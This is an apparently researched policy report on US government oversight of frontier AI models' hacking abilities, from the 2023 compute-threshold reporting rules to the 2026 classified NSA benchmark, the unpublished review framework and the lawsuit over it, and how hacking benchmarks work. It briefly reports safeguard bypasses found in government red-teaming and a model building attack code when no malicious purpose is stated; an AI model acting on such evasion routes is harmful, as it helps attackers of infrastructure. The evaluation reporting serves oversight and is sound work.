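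Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, is a more serious gap for infrastructure. Suppose someone downloads a trillion-parameter model with open weights and trains it on another 10 billion tokens of attack code. By the usual formula, this training takes 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The fine-tuned model might be a much better tool for breaking into a utility than the original.

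The threshold could also cover models that pose no threat. Commerce's proposed rule would require a company to notify the government even if it used 10^26 operations to train a model that only generates video. This is tolerable for a reporting requirement, but it would be much harder to defend delaying a release on the same basis. The June 2026 order uses measured hacking ability instead of a computing threshold.

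### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September, it proposed a rule that would turn this one-off survey into a regular reporting requirement (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in the president's order. The company would have 30 days to answer them, and another seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

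The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is little work for firms of that size, which suggests the reports would not have slowed development much. Smaller firms had more reason to worry about being covered later, since the bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow unless it raised the threshold.

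The rule covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, along with anyone located in the United States. A Chinese developer working in China did not have to report, even if American criminals could download its model.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and study whether American industry can support the national defense. To justify including safety tests of AI models in such a study, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment and security software would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models would be available, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could tamper with them. The bureau also argued that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models, and it wanted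 test results on biological weapons and software flaws for that purpose.

Critics objected that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for the military, and that the president was using it to supervise a consumer technology. The bureau's first three reasons are a reasonably good answer to this objection, because they concern products that the military buys. The fourth is weaker, because knowing that a chatbot can help a criminal attack a water plant, though useful, has little to do with whether factories can supply the armed forces. Still, the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, and the rule was limited to collecting information. A ban on releasing a model would have needed a much stronger legal basis. No court had ruled on the question by the time the order ended.

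The act also kept the answers confidential, so the public never learned what companies had told the government about their models' hacking abilities.

### The rules for critical infrastructure

Executive Order 14110 had a separate section on critical infrastructure, which dealt mostly with the risks of operators' own use of AI. The agencies responsible for each sector had to assess every year how this use might make infrastructure more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Treasury had to publish advice for banks. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to incorporate NIST's general framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for owners and operators, and this requirement led to the guidance of April 2024.

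These tasks would do little to protect a company that used no AI from an attacker who did. The order covered that case elsewhere by directing the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could threaten critical infrastructure or energy security. It also directed the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run trials using AI to look for flaws in government software.

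The infrastructure section directed White House officials to coordinate steps to make the guidelines mandatory, in whole or in part, through regulation within 240 days of their completion. The guidelines stayed voluntary. Counting from the end of April 2024, the 240 days ended in late December, less than a month before President Biden left office.

The order also created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the Department of Homeland Security. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as people from infrastructure companies, universities and civil rights groups. With the board's help, the department published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* on 14 November 2024.

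The framework divided responsibilities among the organizations that supply and use AI. It recommended that cloud providers control access to their data centers and watch for suspicious activity. It recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. Operators were advised to maintain strong cybersecurity, tell customers how they use AI, and share information about how the systems perform. Government bodies and civil society groups had supporting roles.

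This division was sensible because a small utility cannot inspect a frontier model and a developer cannot patch the utility's controllers. But several of the companies that the framework advised had helped write it. Its recommendations, including independent assessment for developers, were voluntary, and it included no way to check whether companies followed them.

### The 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

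On 24 October 2024, the White House (2024) issued the first detailed plan for government testing, as opposed to company reporting, in National Security Memorandum 25. The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute, now the NIST center, the main point of contact for AI developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release. Other agencies would do the work that needed classified information.

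| Agency | Risks to test | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute at NIST | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, models acting autonomously | Unclassified |
| NSA | Help with offensive cyber operations | Classified |
| Department of Energy | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified and unclassified |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute together | Chemical and biological threats | Plan for later classified tests |

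The memorandum divided testing by expertise. Staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory can recognize a dangerous answer about bomb design that a civilian computer scientist would miss, but they can't tell the scientist why it is dangerous. The memorandum also required agencies to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

It also gave the NSA 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far AI could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. This testing was a direct predecessor of the classified hacking test in the June 2026 order, though outsiders can't tell how far the NSA had got with it. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It also had to issue guidance on measuring risks such as the automation of cyberattacks, and it published drafts on managing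 misuse in July 2024 and January 2025.

The memorandum neither had nor needed a trigger comparable to the 10^26 threshold, since it put duties only on agencies and the institute's tests were "subject to private sector cooperation". If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay the release.

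On 20 November 2024, Commerce announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate this work. The institute chaired it. The other members came from the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods together and run joint exercises on subjects including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

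CISA's membership in the taskforce mattered for infrastructure because a tester who knows which programs run in power plants and hospitals can check whether a model finds flaws in those programs. A general test of hacking skill doesn't measure this. The announcement listed the taskforce's subjects and members but gave no results to show how well the arrangement worked.

### Agreements with developers

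The institute could carry out its part of the memorandum only because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to cooperate. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements that gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. It planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart, with which it had agreed in April to cooperate on testing.

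The two institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological knowledge, its hacking skills, its ability to write software and do AI research, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers got around the safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, covered the same areas except safeguards. The institutes warned that the results of both tests were preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

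Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. Their findings on o1 came about two weeks after its release. Customers were therefore using both models before the government's findings were public. The tests may have helped the developers fix problems before release, which was their immediate purpose, but they gave hospitals and utilities no advance warning.

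The two tests roughly met the memorandum's target of two models within 180 days, although the first doesn't strictly count because Anthropic's model was on the market two days before the president signed it.

The agreements remained in effect after the change of president, and the center made new ones. In February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked his predecessor's order, the center announced a research partnership with Scale AI. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. A Scale executive said the company hoped the project would be a blueprint for tests in other areas.

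Voluntary testing began before the June order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came earlier, in May 2026. Five major American developers were already taking part when the order was issued. Details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what the companies promised.

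The agreements went further than the reporting duty because they let government staff examine a model themselves, but they were weaker because a company could presumably withdraw. Under the Biden order, a developer had to report its test results even if it disliked the government's conclusions. No federal rule has required such reporting since January 2025.

### What ended in January 2025 and what continued

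The measures that agencies had built around Executive Order 14110 did not all end with it.

| Instrument | Trigger | Basis | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10^26 operations | Defense Production Act | President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce's quarterly reporting rule | Training above 10^26 operations, done or planned | Defense Production Act and the order | Commerce had not made it final when the order ended |
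| Homeland Security framework | None; voluntary for all parties | Advice of a board that the order created | The department ended its advisory committees' memberships in January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | None; a developer had to cooperate | The president's authority over agencies | It stayed in force until 5 June 2026 |
| Agreements with the NIST center | A major new model from a company that had signed | Consent of both sides | They continued, and three more companies joined |

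Three days after the revocation, the president signed Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as an instruction to terminate all earlier measures for regulating advanced models. The order was a little milder than that, since it let officials decide which measures conflicted with the policy, and they evidently decided that voluntary testing did not.

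The Defense Production Act did not change, so a president could order the reports again without asking Congress. Developers would have more reason to challenge the reporting requirement's legal basis in court than they did when it was new.

The government's testing became narrower. The 2024 memorandum had included risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and threats to privacy and free expression, in voluntary testing. When Commerce renamed the institute in June 2025, it focused the center's work on national security. This change did not clearly weaken the protection of infrastructure, because hacking remained a subject of testing.

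*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, gave the center more tasks. The plan called on it to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in foreign AI systems that American businesses and infrastructure might use. The center was also to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. Agencies were to recruit AI researchers and update the tests as models improved.

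For infrastructure operators, the plan proposed a new center for sharing information about AI-related threats, which Homeland Security would lead with help from the NIST center and the National Cyber Director. It also proposed adding AI to the standard procedures for responding to cyber incidents. All of these were recommendations, without the deadlines President Biden had attached to his. The administration had revoked Biden's safety rules, but its plan still asked the same NIST office to do much of the same testing.

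The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the 2024 memorandum three days after Executive Order 14409. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and it deals mainly with how the military and the intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It keeps some testing by directing the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. The agencies also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work.

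NSPM-11 does not mention NIST or its testing center, and it is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. With the old memorandum gone, the center lost the presidential directive that had made it the developers' main point of contact. It still has that role under the Commerce Department's own policy, along with its agreements with the companies.

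## The June 2026 executive order and its "covered frontier models"

With Executive Order 14409, the federal government began to single out AI models by their hacking ability instead of the computing power behind them. Section 3, which makes this change, has fewer than 400 words and leaves the details to a classified test and a written framework. Officials finished the framework around 1 August 2026 and later refused to release it.

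### How the order came about

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm commentary, attributes the administration's change of mind about testing to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order that spring, and an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

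A later draft made the review voluntary and gave the government 90 days with each model. President Trump called off its signing on 21 May. He thought it was too regulatory, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The government has since acknowledged a seven-page draft dated 24 May, which shows that work on the order continued. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that this draft includes discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authorities. The president signed a version with a 30-day window on 2 June. The same day, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200.

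Mondaq calls the cut from 90 days to 30 the most significant change in the final version, and a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about regulation. The LessWrong post calls it a very small concession, since the signed text was otherwise almost the same as the leaked draft. The larger retreat, from mandatory to voluntary review, had already happened. The lost 60 days could still matter to defenders, because a month is enough time to find out that a model is dangerous but much shorter than the 90 days software maintainers customarily get to repair a flaw.

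### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. They were the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (through the director of the NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the director of CISA). They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). The order's text on the White House website gives NIST only this advisory role, although Tom's Hardware lists it among the agencies building the test.

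Clause (a) directs the three officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's assessment. The word "maintain" suggests that the agencies will keep updating the test, and nothing in the clause stops them from changing the threshold too.

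The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list omits the Treasury and NIST, which help design the process. The wording is slightly unclear, because the only determination clause (a) has mentioned by then is the choice of the threshold. The NSA's director presumably also rules on individual models, since the order names nobody else to do it.

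Clause (b) directs the officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, developers would be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure
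- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access

The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq points out, so a water utility can't tell from the text how to qualify as one. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals get access to covered models where appropriate.

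Clause (b) also sets no consequences for what the review finds. If the NSA's testers found that a model could break into hospital networks at will, the order would not require the developer to delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or even reply. The testers could warn the developer and other agencies and argue for a short list of partners.

Clause (c) provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. But the clause does not restrict the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls, and the order's general provisions expressly preserve those powers.

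The president may have given up little by including clause (c). Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the courts would have quickly blocked a licensing requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute to support one.

### The 30-day window

News reports have often described the window as the last 30 days before a model goes on sale. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking companies to share previews before models "are released to the public". Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, writes of up to 30 days to assess models "before they are released". Both are literally true, since partners get a model before the public does, but they omit that, under clause (b), the window ends with the planned release to other trusted partners.

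If a developer planned to give a model to 50 partner organizations on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners' access. If the order had been in force when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its selected defenders on 7 April, the window would have opened on 8 March at the earliest, even though Anthropic was not planning a public release.

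Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer could give the government two days and still satisfy the order's wording, and the order does not require developers to wait for the testers to finish. The Blaze, a conservative news site, was therefore wrong to call the review period "enforced" in *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026).

The timing can help protect infrastructure because the government sees a dangerous model earlier than it would under the common misreading and can influence who gets the model next. But developers often keep adjusting a model while partners use it, so the public version may differ from the one the NSA examined. The NIST center's agreements with developers are better suited to catching such changes because they allow tests before and after public release.

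Some developers release their models directly to the public without a partner stage, and the text does not address that case. The sensible reading is that the 30 days would then come before the public release, but a developer without partners could argue that the period never starts because it is tied to them.

### What counts as covered

The order's public text defines a covered frontier model as an AI model whose advanced cyber capabilities reach a threshold that the director of the NSA determines, after consultation, through a classified benchmarking process. The definition does not depend on the model's size, training or price, or on its developer's nationality. It also doesn't strictly require the model to be at the frontier, so if the threshold stays fixed while the technology improves, ordinary models will eventually be covered.

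David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, reads the order more narrowly, as meant only for models that bring a step-change in cyber capability. According to the LessWrong post, Sacks is a leader of the faction in the administration that wanted less regulation, and the order was a significant loss for that faction, so his reading is also the one he would prefer. It fits the order's origins, since Mythos Preview was such a jump. It fits the wording less well, because a model can reach a threshold without being much more capable than the models before it.

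The two readings can give different results for a minor version update. If the NSA scored models out of 100 and set the threshold at 60, an update that raised a model's score from 58 to 61 would be covered under the text but not under Sacks's reading, because three points is a small improvement. If the next four updates also added three points each, the model would reach 73 without ever making a step-change. But a strict threshold would also cover every later update of the model, including one that only fixed its spelling, and testers would waste time on models they already understood. The NSA could solve both problems by testing an update only when the score had risen by some total amount since the last full review, but it is unknown whether it does so.

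The order does not exempt models with open weights. Clause (a) refers to "AI models" without qualification, and clause (c) mentions "publication" and "distribution", which fit open weights well, so a sufficiently capable open model could meet the definition. But the framework reportedly exempts open models. The Blaze attributes this to three sources who spoke to Axios, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, also describes the framework as applying to models whose code developers keep private. If so, an open model could be covered under the order but not subject to the procedure for covered models.

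There are practical reasons for such an exemption. Early access for chosen partners makes little sense when everyone will soon be able to download the model, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to give its next model to the NSA. But a warning would be most valuable to a hospital or a utility when the model is open, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release. American developers of open models might well agree to a confidential test if the government offered one.

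A developer that never applies loses very little under the order. The NSA could still test its model after release by buying access or downloading the weights, and clause (a) does not require an application for a designation. But the designation would have no legal effect on the developer, which would only miss the chance to choose partners together with the government. If a developer kept a model entirely for its own use, the pre-release window would not apply, however well the model could hack.

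The order clearly does not cover a model that is dangerous in biology but weak at hacking, because the benchmark assesses only cyber capabilities. Sacks's reading also excludes such a model. The NIST center can still test it for biological risks if the developer agrees, regardless of the NSA's threshold. The exclusion makes sense for an order meant to protect computer systems rather than to catch every dangerous model, although a hospital would have to deal with the effects of an engineered disease as well as a cyberattack.

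### The framework of August 2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

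The White House went over the framework with companies at a staff-level meeting the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia staff also attended, and the participants discussed open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had apparently not seen the final details until that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which cited people familiar with the plans.

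Officials told the companies at the meeting that they would not publish the framework but would host a public event later in the month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Outsiders know about the contents only from leaks and the order itself. The Blaze reports, again from Axios's sources, that the government will keep the models under review in secure environments and that a developer's own employees will face limits on using a new model during the 30 days. That limit would be a large concession, because developers rely on their newest models for their own work. Clause (b) does not mention it, and The Blaze's report is second-hand, so the detail deserves caution. The same article describes the framework itself as classified, which does not fit well with what the White House official had told Axios.

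Politico reported that the vetting would apply only to American developers' top products and would exempt cheaper AI software, according to a summary in Semafor's *View*. Such an exemption would roughly match Sacks's reading. But a cheap model released a year after Mythos Preview might be just as good at finding flaws.

The best evidence of how the scheme works in practice is a list of documents that the government refused to hand over. The 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are almost all emails to AI companies, and they name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials were therefore already approving partners five weeks before the framework was due, and were treating at least one model as covered. This supports Semafor's report that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said the partners'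 names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Apparently, a developer proposes its own customers and the government decides which of them get access first. A small utility that isn't already a customer of one of these companies might never get onto a list.

The text remained unpublished through the autumn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it had not been released, as did *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, on 13 October. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. At the end of October the administration formally refused to release the text.

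### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The suit does not name the NSA, which leads the classified test. The group asked the court to order the release of unclassified records by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

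Within two weeks, the government made its first release, 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the AI industry, reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed him only that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the U.S. chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions. He wondered whether "mostly blank pages *are* the policy".

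On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the records on legal authority, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The government produced none of these, despite an agreement it had made with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages) and could not release even parts of them.

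The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government gave three reasons for withholding it: national security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the protection of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security exemption applies to properly classified information. But when Axios asked about the framework in August, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that the document was not classified then. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only some passages. The 2015 act mainly protects information about threats that companies share with the government, so it seems an odd reason to withhold a document that the government wrote.

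Only one of the 30 records concerned legal authority, and it was the draft order of 24 May. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, argues that the administration set up its review process without legal authority "of any kind", and that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. The first claim is less damaging than it sounds, because agencies need little authority to test models that developers have volunteered. The second goes beyond the order's text, which gives no official the power to stop a release. It could still be true in practice if companies feel unable to refuse, and the withheld documents might help to show whether it is. A judge can examine such records in private and order the release of any that the government has wrongly withheld, but by early November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons for withholding them.

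### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. It doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, so officials can decide whether to do so. The order does not promise transparency, although The Next Web asks whether a hidden framework would be consistent with such a promise.

There is a strong case for keeping the test itself secret. If the questions were published, developers could train their models on them, which would ruin the test, and a hostile government could learn which methods of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. If the threshold were public, a developer could aim just below it. There is also a fair case for keeping the partners' names private. Thieves could use a list of the organizations that hold a powerful hacking model to decide where to look for it, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to protect their customer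 lists.

A Semafor columnist goes further and defends keeping the framework private too. He argues in *View* that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new methods of cyberattack and defense, which any government would want to keep to itself. He also thinks the public is missing little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He concedes that secret approval methods would be unacceptable for medicines or cars. His arguments are in tension, because publishing the framework would do little harm if it contains little of substance.

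Companies need to read the framework because, according to the order, it should set out how the government will protect a developer's secrets and who may handle the model. A company that wasn't at the August meeting has to decide whether to volunteer before it knows these terms, and people in the industry told Semafor that some firms might stay out for that reason. Keeping the framework secret could therefore reduce the number of models the government tests.

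Smaller developers have a further complaint, because three of their largest competitors helped edit the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. No one has shown that the framework favors the three companies, but their joint edits are unlikely to have made it less convenient for them.

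People who disagree about how much testing the government should do agree that the text should be published. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for its release, and senators have raised the issue in a letter. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of federal control over AI, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any decision. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and lead to mistakes that more openness could prevent.

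The argument about mistakes is probably the most relevant to infrastructure. Engineers who run power plants know which software they depend on and could point out a gap in the rules for choosing partners, but they haven't seen those rules. Allied governments have a similar problem. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners.

The government could meet most of these objections by publishing the terms of participation and the criteria for partners while keeping the test, the threshold and the names secret. It says it cannot separate and release any part of the seven pages. That is hard to believe of a document that invites companies to join a voluntary program, though it would be more plausible if every page described security measures.

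### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

The 2026 order covers some of the same ground as President Biden's order of October 2023, but with almost every working part changed.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training (interim threshold; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Hacking ability that reaches a threshold chosen by the director of the NSA |
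| Duty | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and the results of their own tests | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Testing body | The developer itself, for the tests it had to report | The government, through a classified process led by the NSA |
| Scope of risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
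| Publicity | Public definition and threshold; confidential company reports | Classified test and threshold; unpublished framework |
| Consequence | Failing to report would break a legal duty; no power to block a release | No penalty and no power to block a release; the government helps choose who gets early access |

The clearest reversal in the 2026 order is that it replaces compulsory reports with voluntary access to models. With that access, the NSA can look for abilities that the developer never thought to check. The 2026 approach is therefore better for judging a model whose developer cooperates, but it is less likely to reveal that an uncooperative developer is building one.

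The new trigger is better for protecting computer systems because it measures the danger directly. But it leaves developers less certain, since they can no longer calculate before training begins whether a model will be covered. They have to ask the government, and they can only get a reliable answer once there is a model to test.

Trump administration officials told the NIST center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center had published findings on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

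Concern about hacking, the plan for a classified test at the NSA, and the NIST center's voluntary agreements all continued from one president to the next. Both presidents left the final decision to release a model to its developer, at least formally.

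## How testers measure a model's hacking ability, and what the results show

The NSA's benchmark is classified, but two civilian bodies publish results from their own hacking tests. One is the NIST center, which issued the reports described here under earlier names, mostly CAISI. The other is the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Their tests run from written questions to attacks on whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Realistic tests take more work to build, so there are few of them. AISI has 96 short hacking puzzles, but in May 2026 it had only two cyber ranges.

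### Question sets and puzzles

In the simplest kind of test, a model answers written questions and the testers count the correct answers. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that it can use that knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 48 percent on AISI's chemistry questions and 38 percent on its biology questions. Models have since far surpassed the experts in biology, but AISI still considers knowledge "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. Similarly, a model might correctly explain how intruders steal passwords but fail to steal one from a particular computer.

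Other tests measure how often a model refuses. The NIST center has a private set of 30 hacking requests, each with an openly malicious purpose. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused most of them, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But it refused none of the ten technical tasks the center gave it that involved building attack code with no mention of crime. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will refuse to build attack code when the user states no malicious purpose.

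Capture-the-flag puzzles test whether a model can carry out an attack. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The NIST center has used such puzzles since at least 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1 on a set called Cybench (US AISI, 2024). The British institute grades its puzzles by difficulty, and the hardest usually require ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity. No model could complete one of these expert puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

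A model that solves expert puzzles has real technical skill, because its attack had to work, but each puzzle tests only a few skills. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the risk, but the pattern it describes suggests that they overstate it, because they don't reveal these failures.

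AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. The institute timed experts on over a third of the puzzles and used estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but it is unclear by how much, because only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

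### Attacks on real software

ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress. The model captures the early ones by reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the share of available flags the model captures.

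A model can therefore score respectably without producing an attack that would take over a computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 32 percent. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

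The NIST center's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 can be used to compare four models on puzzles and on real software. The center had the developers' external filters switched off for the American models to measure those models' full ability. The number after each ± is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Model | Puzzles solved (of 285) | ExploitBench flags captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
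| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 21.4% ± 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 4.9 points on the puzzles. The standard error of that difference is √(2.7² + 2.8²), or about 3.9 points, so chance could easily have produced the lead. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points, more than ten standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. If a government set a threshold for these scores, the models it covered would depend heavily on the test. A threshold of 45 percent would cover all three American models on the puzzles, but only Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

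ExploitBench resembles the work of an attacker who exploits the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and users installing it. The patch reveals where the flaw is, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws. To test that, people have to run the model on current software and confirm what it reports, as Anthropic's contractors did with Mythos Preview. The score is the number of confirmed flaws. A high number shows that the software's makers have urgent work to do, but nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, or how many of those it found would help someone attack a water plant. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a live system, in which models looked for security mistakes in the cloud platform AISI uses for research.

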